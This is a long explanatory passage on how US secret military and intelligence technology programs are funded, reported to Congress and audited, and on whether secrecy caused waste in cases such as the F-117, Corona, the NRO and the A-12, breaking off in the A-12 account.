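# Failed secret technology programs and whether secrecy hid their waste

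## How secret programs are funded and checked

The United States government buys some of its military and intelligence technology, including aircraft and satellites, in secret, keeping its cost, purpose or existence from the public and most of Congress. Some of these programs produced technology that worked, such as the B-2 stealth bomber. Others lost large sums or collapsed, among them the A-12, a naval attack aircraft, and the Future Imagery Architecture, a family of spy satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites and whose existence was secret until 1992, accumulated billions of dollars in unspent funds. Critics blame secrecy, because it left few outsiders able to see the trouble coming. Others point out that open weapons programs also overrun and collapse. Judging between these views requires knowing who checks an ordinary defence program,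 and which of those people no longer do so when the program is secret.

The Air Force and Space Force together requested $74.3 billion in classified spending for fiscal year 2027, up from $54.6 billion in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*.

### Kinds of secret program

A special access program is a US program whose information officials limit to named, approved people, under rules stricter than those for ordinary Top Secret material. Such a program can hold information at any level of classification, according to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, so it is not a level above Top Secret. Under the Department of Defense's governing directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials may "read in", or formally admit, only someone who has the right clearance, needs to know the material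 and will contribute to running or overseeing the program. Between 75 and 80 percent of the Pentagon's special access programs are for developing and buying technology, according to a Pentagon training course that The War Zone cites.

The government discloses the existence of an *acknowledged* program, such as the B-21 bomber, but keeps its details secret. Most of the money for these programs appears in the public budget. The government conceals the existence of an *unacknowledged* program, and it classifies the funding or disguises it under other budget lines. The RQ-170 drone was unacknowledged until the Air Force disclosed it. A *waived* program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress, so only the leaders of the defence committees receive details.

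Programs are also divided internally into compartments, which are separately controlled bodies of secret information that a person may see only after being admitted to them. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the instruction that implements the directive, describes a hierarchy with a broad "umbrella" at the top, compartments under it, and sub-compartments under those. A legislator with access to an umbrella can see everything beneath it except the waived parts. An engineer or accountant can see only the parts that the job requires, and may know the cost of one component but have no way to calculate the total.

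Intelligence spending is budgeted separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* divides it into a National Intelligence Program, for the strategic needs of policymakers, and a Military Intelligence Program, for tactical military needs. ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, put the national request at $81.9 billion in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and said it would release almost no further detail. The total was secret until 2007, except for disclosures in 1997 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends*. The military program's 2027 request rose by 49 percent, and the Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reports that the Pentagon would not say what the extra $16.4 billion was for.

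Much of this money is in the budgets of departments that do not control it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process* describes national intelligence funds in these budgets as "fenced", and agencies justify them to Congress in classified books. The Air Force's 2027 request, for example, contains $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent of the department's total, that will pass through to other agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the practice goes back more than six decades. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this sum is also part of the $74.3 billion marked as classified.

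### From request to appropriation

Suppose the Navy wants a new aircraft. The program office, the team of officials who will manage the program, decides how much money to request. If the program is open, the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office can test that figure against an independent cost estimate, made by analysts who answer to neither the program office nor the contractor. The department's comptroller reviews the request, and the department then sends its justification to Congress in books that anyone can read. Rival manufacturers, reporters and retired engineers read them.

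A secret program keeps the internal checks of an ordinary program, at least on paper, but has no outside readers. The Department of Defense directive puts the comptroller in charge of all budget reviews for special access programs and makes the head of the cost office the Secretary's chief independent adviser on what they cost. Both sit on the oversight committee, which the Deputy Secretary chairs. But the directive's passage on the cost office does not promise an independent estimate for every program, and the office's analysts have to qualify for access like everyone else.

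Congress then votes twice. An authorization approves the program and sets an amount for it, and an appropriation supplies the money. The armed services committees handle authorization for most defence programs, and the intelligence committees handle it for national intelligence. The appropriations committees handle appropriations for both. Any member can look up an open program's line in the tables, ask a staff member to study it and offer an amendment. Secret lines go into a classified annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the annex contains a schedule of amounts and that the bill adopts the schedule by reference, so senators vote on sums that the bill does not print. The same year's defence appropriation is $1.07 trillion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for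 the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so a few billion dollars in an annex do not stand out.

A Department of Defense instruction determines who can study the annex properly. Members of the defence committees may see every non-waived program in their jurisdiction, while members of the intelligence committees may see only those the Pentagon has designated as intelligence work. Other legislators can apply, and if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary decides. Only two staff members on each committee, one for the majority and one for the minority, may hold access to all the non-waived programs, and legislators' personal staff get no access. Since members of Congress rely on staff to read budget documents line by line, the limit on staff probably matters more than the limit on members.

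For a waived program, access narrows to the committee chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager, and the Pentagon shows the budget papers only to the staff directors.

### What the law requires the Pentagon to report

Congress passed the main reporting law for these programs in 1987, after a dispute over the secret cost of the B-2. The law, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, calls for two yearly reports to the armed services and appropriations committees. By 1 March the Secretary of Defense is to report the total budget request for special access programs. For each program, the report also gives a description, the milestones, the actual cost in every past year, the estimated total cost, and a forecast for the four years after the coming budget. By 1 February the Secretary is to list each new program, with the reason for its special status, a cost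 estimate, and any existing programs with a similar technology or mission. Identifying similar programs helps prevent two secret offices from paying for the same thing because neither knows of the other.

The yearly reporting duties in section 119(a) and (b) appear to have lapsed. A 2016 act, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to a different section, lists both among the reports that the Pentagon need not submit after 31 December 2021, and they are not among the few it exempts from that cut-off. The change is easy to miss because Congress did not amend section 119 itself. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, in a copy checked on 12 August 2026, still has the full text and lists no amendment after 2001. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) says that the reporting requirements "are still in law today". They do remain in the text, but on the best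 reading of the note, the Pentagon no longer has to report each year.

It is not certain that the Pentagon's duty to report under section 119 has ended. PolicyRisk's *Special Access Programs*, a commercial copy of the law as of April 2026, still includes the termination note, but it omits the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress could have revived the reports. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, which covers secret programs in agencies that other reporting laws miss, also still refers to the Pentagon's obligation to report under section 119. The Pentagon may well keep sending the reports even if the law no longer requires them, because the committees that want them also control its money.

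The notice rule, which Congress added in 1990, is still in force. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees. It must also normally give 14 days' notice before it changes a program's classification or makes its secrets public. The 30-day rule is weaker than it looks, because the law does not say what the notice must contain. The yearly report on new programs had to include a cost estimate, but it is one of the two reports that seem to have lapsed.

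Under the waiver in subsection (e), the Secretary may leave information out of a report after deciding, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for leaving it out, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, says eight legislators may be told about a waived program. The statute lists twelve posts because it counts the two defence appropriations subcommittees separately, though one person can hold two of the posts. As worded, the waiver covers the yearly reports and the reports on changes in classification, but not the 30-day notice.

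Section 119a covers programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter set of extra restrictions, and its yearly reports are not on the termination list. Programs under tighter restrictions may therefore now have a weaker duty to report. Since 2021, the same section, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, has also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting the defence committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction. Outside the Pentagon, *50 USC 2426* requires similar yearly reports from the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, and other U.S. Code provisions require them from several other departments.

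### Contract and payment

Once a program is funded, its office signs a contract. In an open competition, several firms bid, and a loser can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress. A secret program can invite only firms whose employees it is willing to give access to the program, which leaves fewer competitors who know what the work ought to cost. Employees of the winning firm also have a harder time reporting problems, because the Department of Defense directive bars contractors from giving program material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the director of the Pentagon's central office for special access programs.

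Developing an aircraft takes years, and few companies could wait until delivery to be paid. The government therefore makes progress payments, which cover a share of the contractor's costs as the work goes on. The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines the bills, including those for secret programs. For these programs, the directive calls for arrangements that give auditors the information they need without a detailed briefing. An auditor can then confirm that a firm worked the thousand hours it billed for a part, but one who does not know what the part does will find it much harder to judge whether it should have taken that many hours.

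The program office tracks schedule and cost with a method called earned value, which compares the budgeted value of the work done with the value of the work planned and the money spent. For example, a hypothetical program has a total budget of $1,000 and plans to finish $100 worth of work in its first year. By the end of that year, the contractor has finished $80 worth and spent $110 on it. The program is therefore $20 worth of work behind schedule and $30 over cost. Its cost efficiency is 80/110, or about 0.73, so each dollar spent has bought about 73 cents' worth of planned work.

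The estimate at completion is the forecast total cost of the contract, revised as work proceeds. The simplest version assumes that the rest of the job will go as the first part did, and divides the total budget by the efficiency so far:

1,000 ÷ (80/110) = 1,375

A hopeful manager would assume that the bad first year was a one-off and that the remaining 920 of work will cost exactly what was budgeted, for a total of 110 + 920 = 1,030. A pessimist would divide the remaining work by the cost efficiency times the schedule ratio of 80/100, because late programs often pay extra to catch up. Adding the 110 already spent gives a total of about 1,691. The three estimates use the same data but differ by more than half the original budget because they make different assumptions about the future.

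The figure of 80 is also less certain than it looks, because someone has to judge how much of the work is finished. If the contractor claims credit for another 20 of half-done tasks, efficiency rises to 100/110, the estimate falls to 1,100, and a serious overrun looks modest. Earned value works well when someone with no stake in the answer can inspect the hardware and dispute the 80. In an open program that person might be a Pentagon cost analyst, a committee staff member or a GAO auditor, but in a secret program it has to be someone already cleared into the program.

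Operational testers get involved later, when there is something to fly or launch. Under the directive, the Pentagon's director of testing chooses which secret purchases to oversee, in coordination with the offices that control access to them. Oversight of open programs has also weakened at this stage, which has narrowed the gap between them and secret programs. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and cut its independent testing office. Officials defend the change as a saving, while critics expect it to prove costly.

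### Audit after the fact

GAO can review an open program because a committee asks or because its own staff suspect a problem. For secret programs, the Department of Defense instruction lets officials give eligible GAO staff access only for a specific task. Unless a law has already ordered the work, the central office must first consult the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. GAO therefore cannot look through secret programs for problems, and someone who already knows about a program has to suspect a problem first.

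The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can get access to secret programs by citing the needs of oversight. But the Inspector General Act allows the Secretary of Defense to stop an audit or investigation to protect national security, provided that Congress is notified.

Internal auditors can uncover financial problems even in secret programs. In 1983 they found large discrepancies in the accounts of Yellow Fruit, an unacknowledged program that provided security and counterintelligence support to missions in Central America. Its director had pretended to retire from the Army and start a consulting firm. The War Zone describes receipts of $56,000 for desk calculators, an FBI investigation and several courts-martial. It also reports that the Army's top officers had never been briefed on the program, which operated from a commercial office suite 15 minutes' drive from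 the Pentagon. New staff in special access programs still learn about Yellow Fruit in training as the reason for many of the later controls.

### Three things called waste

People who complain of waste in secret programs can mean different kinds of loss, and a check that catches one kind may miss the others. If the Pentagon cancels the invented program after the first year and can use none of the work, it has lost the 110 it spent. This loss is easy to count, but people can easily misjudge it, because cancelling early may have saved the Pentagon the other 1,265.

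If the program instead delivers its aircraft for 1,375, the government may have spent more than the job needed, but the overrun of 375 does not measure the excess. The original budget of 1,000 may have been far too low, in which case the final price was fair. Or the contractor may have padded the budget, in which case some of the original 1,000 was wasted too. Only a comparison with similar work elsewhere can settle the question. Cost analysts and rival bidders supply such comparisons, but secrecy compartments make them scarce.

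Money can also sit unspent. If Congress provides 300 for the year and the program spends 110, the remaining 190 stays in its account. The government has not lost it, but other programs cannot use it, and appropriators who do not know about the balance may add to it the following year. An accountant with access to the ledger can find idle money without knowing anything about aircraft. The public usually cannot find it, because accounting rules let agencies alter their published statements to protect classified spending. The NRO's unspent billions were idle money, while most of the money lost on the A-12 went to an aircraft that never flew. Their sum is therefore a poor measure of how well either program was managed.

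## Three explanations of why secret programs waste money

Fewer people check a secret program than an ordinary defence program, but that alone does not show why some secret programs lost so much money. Critics of secrecy think it both hides waste and adds to it. Others who have studied failed programs blame low bids, unproven technology and optimistic managers, and they find the same faults in programs that were never secret. Many engineers and officials who ran secret programs think that a small expert team with few reviewers saves time and money, and that layers of oversight added later caused the waste.

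### Secrecy as a cause of waste

In 1986 the Philadelphia Inquirer sent a reporter, Tim Weiner, to Washington to investigate Pentagon spending. He found hundreds of blank spaces in the budget where dollar figures should have been, and he worked out the hidden amount by subtraction. If the Pentagon published a research total of $50 billion and the open lines came to $40 billion, the other $10 billion was secret. His articles won a Pulitzer Prize and became a book, which he discussed in C-SPAN's *Blank Check* (1990). He argued that the Pentagon kept its spending secret "primarily to avert criticism and evaluation". He recalled an Air Force weapons designer who gave him three reasons for running a secret program. The program might truly need secrecy, which the designer thought was true of about five. It might be "so stupid that you don't want anybody to know about it". Or its managers might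 want to spend money without having to account for it.

Weiner claimed that secrecy keeps the public from learning about ordinary waste and that it makes programs cost more. These claims need different evidence. To support the first, he compared two spacecraft. In 1990 NASA's $1.5 billion Hubble Space Telescope showed faults in orbit, and anyone could join the argument about what had gone wrong. Around the same time, by his account, a $1.3 billion NRO satellite fell out of orbit and burned up, and no public inquiry followed. Outsiders had little means of checking what had happened to it. The comparison is better evidence that secrecy limits debate than that it causes waste, since openness had not kept NASA from launching a faulty telescope. Any saving from openness would come later, if engineers on the next project learned from the argument.

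The B-2 bomber is a stronger example because the lack of debate may have cost money directly. Weiner said that only four members of Congress knew the planned cost when the program began. By the time the rest could debate it, Northrop was already building the aircraft. According to Collier, the government bought 20 bombers for $44.7 billion, or more than $2.2 billion each. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the bomber's purpose, so secrecy does not explain all of that price. But a debate in the early 1980s, unlike one in 1989, could have stopped the program before the government spent the development money.

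In a review of Weiner's book, Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, praised its history but called its analysis "simplistic" for treating every abuse of secret money alike. The same objection applies to what Weiner counted as waste. He included weapons for fighting a long nuclear war, which he thought useless however well their managers controlled costs. Open debate might have led to their cancellation, but Weiner had less evidence on the separate question of whether secrecy makes managers worse at delivering what they promised.

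The fullest official criticism came from a commission that Congress created to study government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know, and concludes that it had become a system "in which accountability barely exists". Members of both parties supported the report, which Moynihan called unanimous in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997). But the commission studied decisions to classify information and did not examine particular secret operations. It gave good reasons to expect waste without measuring any in a weapons program.

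Some of those reasons concern motive. The Moynihan Commission warned that officials who welcome "insulation from outside scrutiny" may extend secrecy beyond what the law allows. In the commission's *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry, who had worked through thousands of classified pages on missing servicemen. Kerry thought that no more than a couple of hundred still mattered, and that officials had more often kept papers secret "to hide negative political information, not secrets". Those papers had nothing to do with buying weapons, but his account makes it hard to assume that officials classify only what an enemy could use.

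Secrecy can also add to costs when everyone involved is honest. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force, which the commissioners cited, warned that classifying technical information could do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". Stealth technology nearly suffered this way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the Pentagon's research agency did not invite Lockheed when it asked firms in 1974 to propose a small stealthy fighter. Lockheed had already made its spy planes about a hundred times less visible to radar, but it could not advertise this because the work was for the CIA. The company entered the competition only after one of its designers obtained a CIA letter that let it disclose a few details. Without that letter, the Pentagon would have chosen among firms that knew less.

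Secrecy also costs money directly, through locks, guards and background checks. The Moynihan Commission put the cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion in 1995, including $2.9 billion spent by contractors. That total left out the CIA, and the contractors' share was based on a sample of 23 companies. Much of the money protected real secrets, but some of it paid for duplication. The commission's *Rethinking Classification* describes a security officer from a large contractor who produced a thick set of forms from different program managers, many of which required the same information.

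Steven Aftergood applied the argument to Congress in *Get Smarter* (1994), published in Secrecy & Government Bulletin, the newsletter he wrote for the Federation of American Scientists. He wrote that unnecessary secrecy "ultimately damages the very activity which it is intended to protect". The NRO had 25 people working on its budget, then about $6.5 billion a year, and the Senate Intelligence Committee had one person to check it. A committee staff member had admitted that the committee did not scrutinise most of the "base budget", the part of an agency's request presented as continuing activity. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sat on the committee, complained that its budget hearings were "designed more to titillate than to inform".

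A committee with one budget analyst would miss things in an open budget too, so part of Aftergood's complaint is about staffing. Secrecy matters because it kept outsiders, who read open budgets, from catching what the committee missed.

### Failures that open programs share

The Pentagon's open programs also have a poor record. In *Streamlining DOD Acquisition*, Drew, Dietrick and Chittenden trace a cycle of overruns and delays on large programs back to at least the late 1960s. The C-5 cargo plane, an open program from that period, had what Weiner called the first billion-dollar overrun in Pentagon history. The Mitchell Institute (2021) looked for common causes across eight programs from the early 1980s to the 2010s, including the secret A-12 and open programs such as the B-1B bomber.

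Low bids are one such cause, and they can produce overruns even when every bidder is honest. Suppose a satellite will cost 100, and five firms estimate it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If the government picks the lowest bid, it hires the firm that underestimated the most, and the program overruns by 25 percent. A firm that bids low on purpose makes the overrun larger. Alden Munson, then the top US official for buying intelligence systems, told a 2008 conference that Boeing had done this to win the contract for the Future Imagery Architecture satellites. According to SpaceNews (2008), he described it as a typical way for a contractor to enter a new line of business.

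Munson also blamed the government for accepting a price that was far too low and for handing much of its own management role to the contractor. "We decided to let the rabbits mind the carrot patch," he said. He added that requirements grow because technology improves during the years it takes to build a satellite, and both the government and the contractor feel pressure to add the improvements halfway through. He advised the government to hold competitions only where real competitors exist, avoid starting programs it cannot afford, and fund programs at the level of an independent cost estimate. The problems he described and the remedies he proposed apply to both secret and non-secret programs.

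Optimistic estimates also have an advantage inside the government. New programs compete for money, and a manager who promises a cheaper aircraft sooner is more likely to get approval than one who gives a cautious figure. Unproven technology makes the promise harder to disprove, since no one has built it before and past prices are a poor guide.

This account is convincing on how programs end up with bad numbers, but weaker on why the numbers go uncorrected for so long. On the C-5, a Pentagon cost analyst found and exposed the overrun. President Nixon had him fired for it, according to Weiner, and a federal court later gave him his job back. Openness did not prevent the overrun or protect the analyst, but Congress and the public learned about the extra cost. An analyst on a secret program who told them would have risked prosecution as well as his job.

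Secrecy can also affect low bids by reducing the number of bidders. With two bidders instead of five, the lowest estimate is likely to be less extreme, so honest error might be less of a problem in a secret competition, but fewer rivals can challenge the price. Munson's remedy also assumes that an independent analyst has access to the program.

Secrecy could still increase waste even if open and secret programs fail for the same reasons. If low bids caused a quarter of open programs and half of secret ones to fail, secrecy would have doubled the rate of failure from that cause. Testing this requires the failure rate for each group, and outsiders do not have it for secret programs. Even insiders may struggle to determine it. The Moynihan Commission found about 150 approved special access programs at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, and noted that officials had difficulty accounting for all such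 programs and their money when one agency paid for a program and another ran it.

### Small teams with few reviewers

Defenders of secret programs usually begin with the F-117, the first stealth fighter. The Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft, first built two smaller demonstrators, which it began flying in 1977. The Pentagon paid $20 million for them and Lockheed paid $10 million. Lockheed received the contract for the fighter on 16 November 1978 and first flew the aircraft 31 months later, on 18 June 1981. It entered service in October 1983, five years after the contract. The Air Force monitored the work with six officers, "which was delightful", said Alan Brown, Lockheed's first program manager. Another manager handled the contracts and paperwork, leaving Brown "more time to do real work".

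The whole program cost $6.56 billion for 59 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). That is about $111 million each. The Air Force preferred to quote the "flyaway" price of $42.6 million, which covers the aircraft but not development or other costs.

When the Pentagon admitted in 1988 that the F-117 existed, officials presented it as a model program and gave much of the credit to the lighter procurement rules and oversight of secret programs. A few years later the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had grown by 53 percent and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. Inflation and a shortage of aerospace workers caused some of the trouble, and so did secrecy. Each worker needed a clearance that took several months, a delay that "held us back," according to Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk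 Works. Workers still waiting for clearance were kept in a shop known as "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret.

The F-117 was still a success, and was developed quickly for a new kind of aircraft, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to secrecy. Lockheed first tested the riskiest idea on cheap demonstrators. It took the engines from a Navy fighter, the flight-control computers from the F-16 and the navigation system from the B-52, so its engineers could concentrate on stealth. The Air Force accepted an aircraft that was good enough. An open program could have done all of this. Secrecy may have helped by keeping away officials who would have asked for new engines and extra features, but no one built a stealth fighter openly in the same years for comparison.

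Rich is the man most often held up as proof that secrecy works, but he also supported outside oversight, which is a serious concession to the critics. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"*, he credited "a minimum amount of formal reporting" but also wrote that the team had received an appropriate amount of oversight. He was sharper in his memoirs, which Collier quotes, writing that the country needs to protect its technology but that nobody needs to "hide behind secrecy" to conceal errors or to keep outside agencies from checking the work.

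#### Corona's early failures

Corona, the first US spy satellite program, shows how much patience a new technology can require. The CIA and the Air Force launched the satellites under the cover name Discoverer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, the first attempt failed on 21 January 1959, when small rockets on the upper stage ignited too early. In April a capsule came down on the wrong side of the planet. Two launches in June missed their planned orbits, two missions failed in August, and managers then grounded the program for tests and changes.

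Richard Bissell, who managed the program at the CIA, called it "a most heartbreaking business". A test pilot can describe what went wrong with an aircraft, but Bissell's engineers never saw a failed satellite again. They had to work out the fault from its radio signals, try a fix, and launch another satellite to see whether they had guessed right.

On 19 August 1960 an Air Force crew caught a capsule of exposed film as it fell towards the Pacific near Hawaii. That one mission provided more coverage of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights, according to the CIA (1995). Analysts found 64 Soviet airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in the pictures. The timing mattered because the Soviets had shot down a U-2 less than four months earlier. The program was still unreliable, and only 12 of its first 30 missions, from 1960 to 1962, were productive. The cameras' resolution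 improved from about 40 feet to 5 feet by 1967, and the program ran until 1972.

Corona is poor evidence that hiding costs and failures helps, because its launches and many of its failures were public. Time reported in 1960 that twelve Discoverers had failed to complete their missions, that the expense was climbing to $100 million that year, and that each failure brought more critics. Secrecy hid the satellites' purpose, so the critics did not know the best reason for persisting. President Eisenhower and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, did know it, and they asked about the failures and let the work continue. Their decision is good evidence that a few well-informed leaders can make a better choice than a badly informed public.

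To the people running a program, persisting with one that will never work also looks the same as persisting with one that will. Managers of a doomed aircraft can say, as Bissell's team could, that the next attempt will fix the problem. Corona's overseers could at least see whether each mission returned film, while the overseers of an aircraft that has never flown have only estimates of its progress.

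#### Kohler and Fitzgerald on the NRO

In *One Officer's Perspective*, Kohler (2002), a retired CIA officer who had spent almost 20 years on NRO programs, made the most direct argument that oversight causes waste. Kohler claimed that the old NRO, which had separate Air Force, CIA and Navy teams under a small central staff, had built most of its satellites on time and within budget. Program managers "were kings", Kohler wrote. They controlled cost, schedule and performance, and could trade one off against another.

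In the early 1990s the government merged the teams, admitted that the NRO existed and removed the special access rules from its individual programs. Kohler thought Congress then began to micromanage the agency. Its financial oversight staff grew to more than 100 people, and its managers relied too much on earned value and on a "flawed" process for independent cost estimates. With so many people involved in each decision, nobody could realistically be held accountable for the result. He expected more overruns and longer delays.

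Kohler considered the merger a more basic cause of the decline than openness. The old teams had competed, and their rivalry restrained spending. In the mid-1980s the Air Force team wanted to build a large new satellite system for intercepting signals. The CIA team argued that the need was weak and the price too high, and offered to improve one of its existing systems instead. William Casey, then CIA director, sided with the CIA team. Kohler had worked for the CIA, so this account comes from the winning side. If it is right, the old NRO controlled costs partly because a rival with full access could challenge a bad proposal, which is different from leaving managers alone. Kohler also complained that the newer NRO had handed too many decisions to its contractors, which amounts to too little government control.

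Dennis Fitzgerald, the NRO's deputy director, replied in the same CIA journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, with *Commentary on "The Decline of the National Reconnaissance Office"* (2002). He explained that "within budget" had meant within the figure the NRO gave Congress, and that the NRO used to add 20 to 30 percent to a contractor's bid before asking for the money. For example, if a contractor bid 100, the NRO requested 125, and the satellite cost 120, it was 20 percent over its contract but still under budget. The NRO stopped adding the margin in 1995, after Congress found that the agency had built up $3.7 billion in excess funds.

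Fitzgerald's point badly weakens the old NRO's record as evidence that small teams control costs, but it does not show that the margin was foolish. Contractors often bid too low, so a request of 125 may have been a more realistic forecast than the bid of 100. The NRO then switched to budgeting for the average or most likely cost, and a program with no margin above that will often exceed its budget. Some of the overruns Kohler expected could therefore come from the new budgeting method, even if managers performed exactly as before.

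Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. Kohler's last years in government coincided with the military build-up of the early 1980s, when the NRO was, in Fitzgerald's words, "lavishly funded". In the 1990s Congress wanted the same intelligence for less money. Fitzgerald also wrote that overseers had once accepted that a failed satellite "had reached too far", but now asked whom to fire.

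The two men agreed that managers had lost freedom, but they differed on whether this did harm. Fitzgerald accepted that managers had been kings, and he attributed the change entirely to greater oversight by Congress and other reviewers. He called the NRO's cost estimates the most refined in the business and blamed any trouble on how people used them. He argued that the best engineering decisions "are the ones debated in public" and the worst are those "hidden from scrutiny under the cloak of security". He was defending a review at which intelligence and defence officials with a stake in a purchase could state their views. By "public" he seems to have meant a wider circle of officials inside the government, so his argument supports adding cleared reviewers but has little bearing on whether to tell voters.

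### Where the explanations predict different things

All three explanations allow for a secret program that costs too much. They differ on what an investigator should find inside it.

| Question | If secrecy is to blame | If ordinary procurement is to blame | If added oversight is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people who could stop the program have the facts? | No, because access rules kept the facts from them | Yes, but they were too hopeful or did not act | Yes, because managers held both the facts and the power until reviewers divided it |
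| Did officials tell Congress? | Late, or in a form that hid the total | About as fully as they would for an open program | They told a few leaders, and wider disclosure brought interference |
| Could auditors trace the money? | Not without access they lacked | Yes, and they would find an ordinary overrun | Yes, but their demands took up time and staff |
| Do similar open programs fail in the same way? | Less often, or outsiders catch the problem sooner | Yes, about as often | More often, because they have more reviewers |
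| Are a few cleared overseers enough? | No | They do about as well as a larger number | Yes, if they are expert |

Before blaming secrecy, investigators have to find out why someone lacked the facts. A manager hiding an overrun from superiors is not evidence against secrecy, because managers of open programs do that too. The critics need a case in which access rules stopped someone who would normally have examined the program. The A-12 may be such a case, because the Pentagon's own cost analysts gained access to its data only on 26 March 1990, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026).

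"Telling Congress" is also ambiguous. Officials can disclose every part of a cost without stating the total, and legislators can receive a figure and not read it.

Secret programs are also hard to compare with open ones because the government tends to reserve its strictest secrecy for its most ambitious technology, and ambitious programs fail more often whether or not they are secret. A fair comparison would match a secret satellite with an open one of similar difficulty, but few such pairs exist. Outsiders learn about secret programs mainly when one collapses or when officials declassify a success they are proud of, so both sides of the debate can cite striking examples without knowing how typical they are.

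More than one explanation can apply to the same program. A contractor may win with a bid that is far too low, and the analyst who would have noticed may have no access to the program. When the program collapses, Congress may respond with reviews that slow the next one. To assign blame, an investigator would have to work out how much money the government could still have saved when someone with access, expertise and authority first looked at the figures.

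## Could officials who might have stopped the A-12 aircraft see its costs?

In 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy to have a replacement for the A-6 Intruder, a carrier-based attack aircraft, in service by 1994. The replacement, the A-12, would be hard to detect on radar, and the Navy ran it as a special access program from the beginning. Two teams of manufacturers worked on rival designs, and on 13 January 1988 the Navy chose the team of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The companies agreed to build eight aircraft for flight tests and five airframes for ground tests, and to make the first flight in June 1990. The Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991, before the companies had assembled a single aircraft.

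The engineering alone could have produced a large overrun. Lockheed had tested stealth on two cheap demonstrators before building the F-117, but the A-12's builders went straight to full development without a prototype, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991). They had too little experience with the airframe's composite materials, and they allowed nine months from design to assembly instead of the usual fourteen. The builders were also on opposing teams competing for the Air Force's next fighter. A Pentagon analyst interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) thought each had held back technology that could have helped the A-12.

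None of this explains why Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was still recommending the aircraft to Congress in April 1990. By then the companies' own monthly reports pointed to a cost at least half a billion dollars above the most the government had agreed to pay.

### What the 1988 contract made the companies pay

The Navy used a fixed-price-incentive contract, which sets a target cost and a ceiling price, the most the government will pay. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives a target cost of $3.981 billion and a target profit of $398 million, for a target price of $4.379 billion. The government would pay 60 cents of each dollar above the target cost, and the other 40 cents would come out of the companies' profit. Once the price reached the ceiling of $4.777 billion, the companies would bear all further costs.

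The price could therefore rise by $398 million before it hit the ceiling. Since the government was paying 60 percent of the extra cost, $663 million of extra cost would use up that room (in millions of dollars):

398 ÷ 0.60 = 663

3,981 + 663 = 4,644

The companies had to pay all costs above about $4.64 billion. At that cost they would still make a profit of about $133 million, and they would lose money only if the cost passed the ceiling. If it passed the ceiling by $1 billion, they would lose $1 billion, which is about $1.4 billion worse than the profit they had agreed to.

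| Final cost ($ million) | Government pays | Companies' profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3,981 (target) | 4,379 | +398 |
| 4,644 | 4,777 | +133 |
| 4,777 (ceiling) | 4,777 | 0 |
| 5,777 | 4,777 | −1,000 |
| 7,500 (Navy forecast at cancellation) | 4,777 | −2,723 |

GAO confirms that the 60 percent was the government's share, although in its summary it describes the sharing as starting at the target price, not the target cost. The contract also allowed for economic changes such as inflation, so the actual thresholds would have moved a little.

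The ceiling made bad news about costs less alarming. An official who heard that the A-12 would finish $500 million over the ceiling could reply that the companies would have to pay the excess. That was true only as long as they could afford the loss and were willing to finish the aircraft. Defence auditors who examined McDonnell Douglas in 1990 found its finances weak by industry standards, though they did not think this endangered the contract.

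### Warnings in 1989

Debbie D'Angelo, a civilian cost analyst, joined the Navy's A-12 office in August 1988. She received the companies' cost reports every month and regularly briefed the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld. *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a teaching case published by IMA, an association of management accountants, describes how her estimates rose. In early 1989 she forecast a final cost of $4.575 billion, with a worst case of around $5 billion. By July she was warning that the cost would exceed the ceiling by more than $200 million. Elberfeld gave his superiors an estimate of $4.415 billion in both May and August that year.

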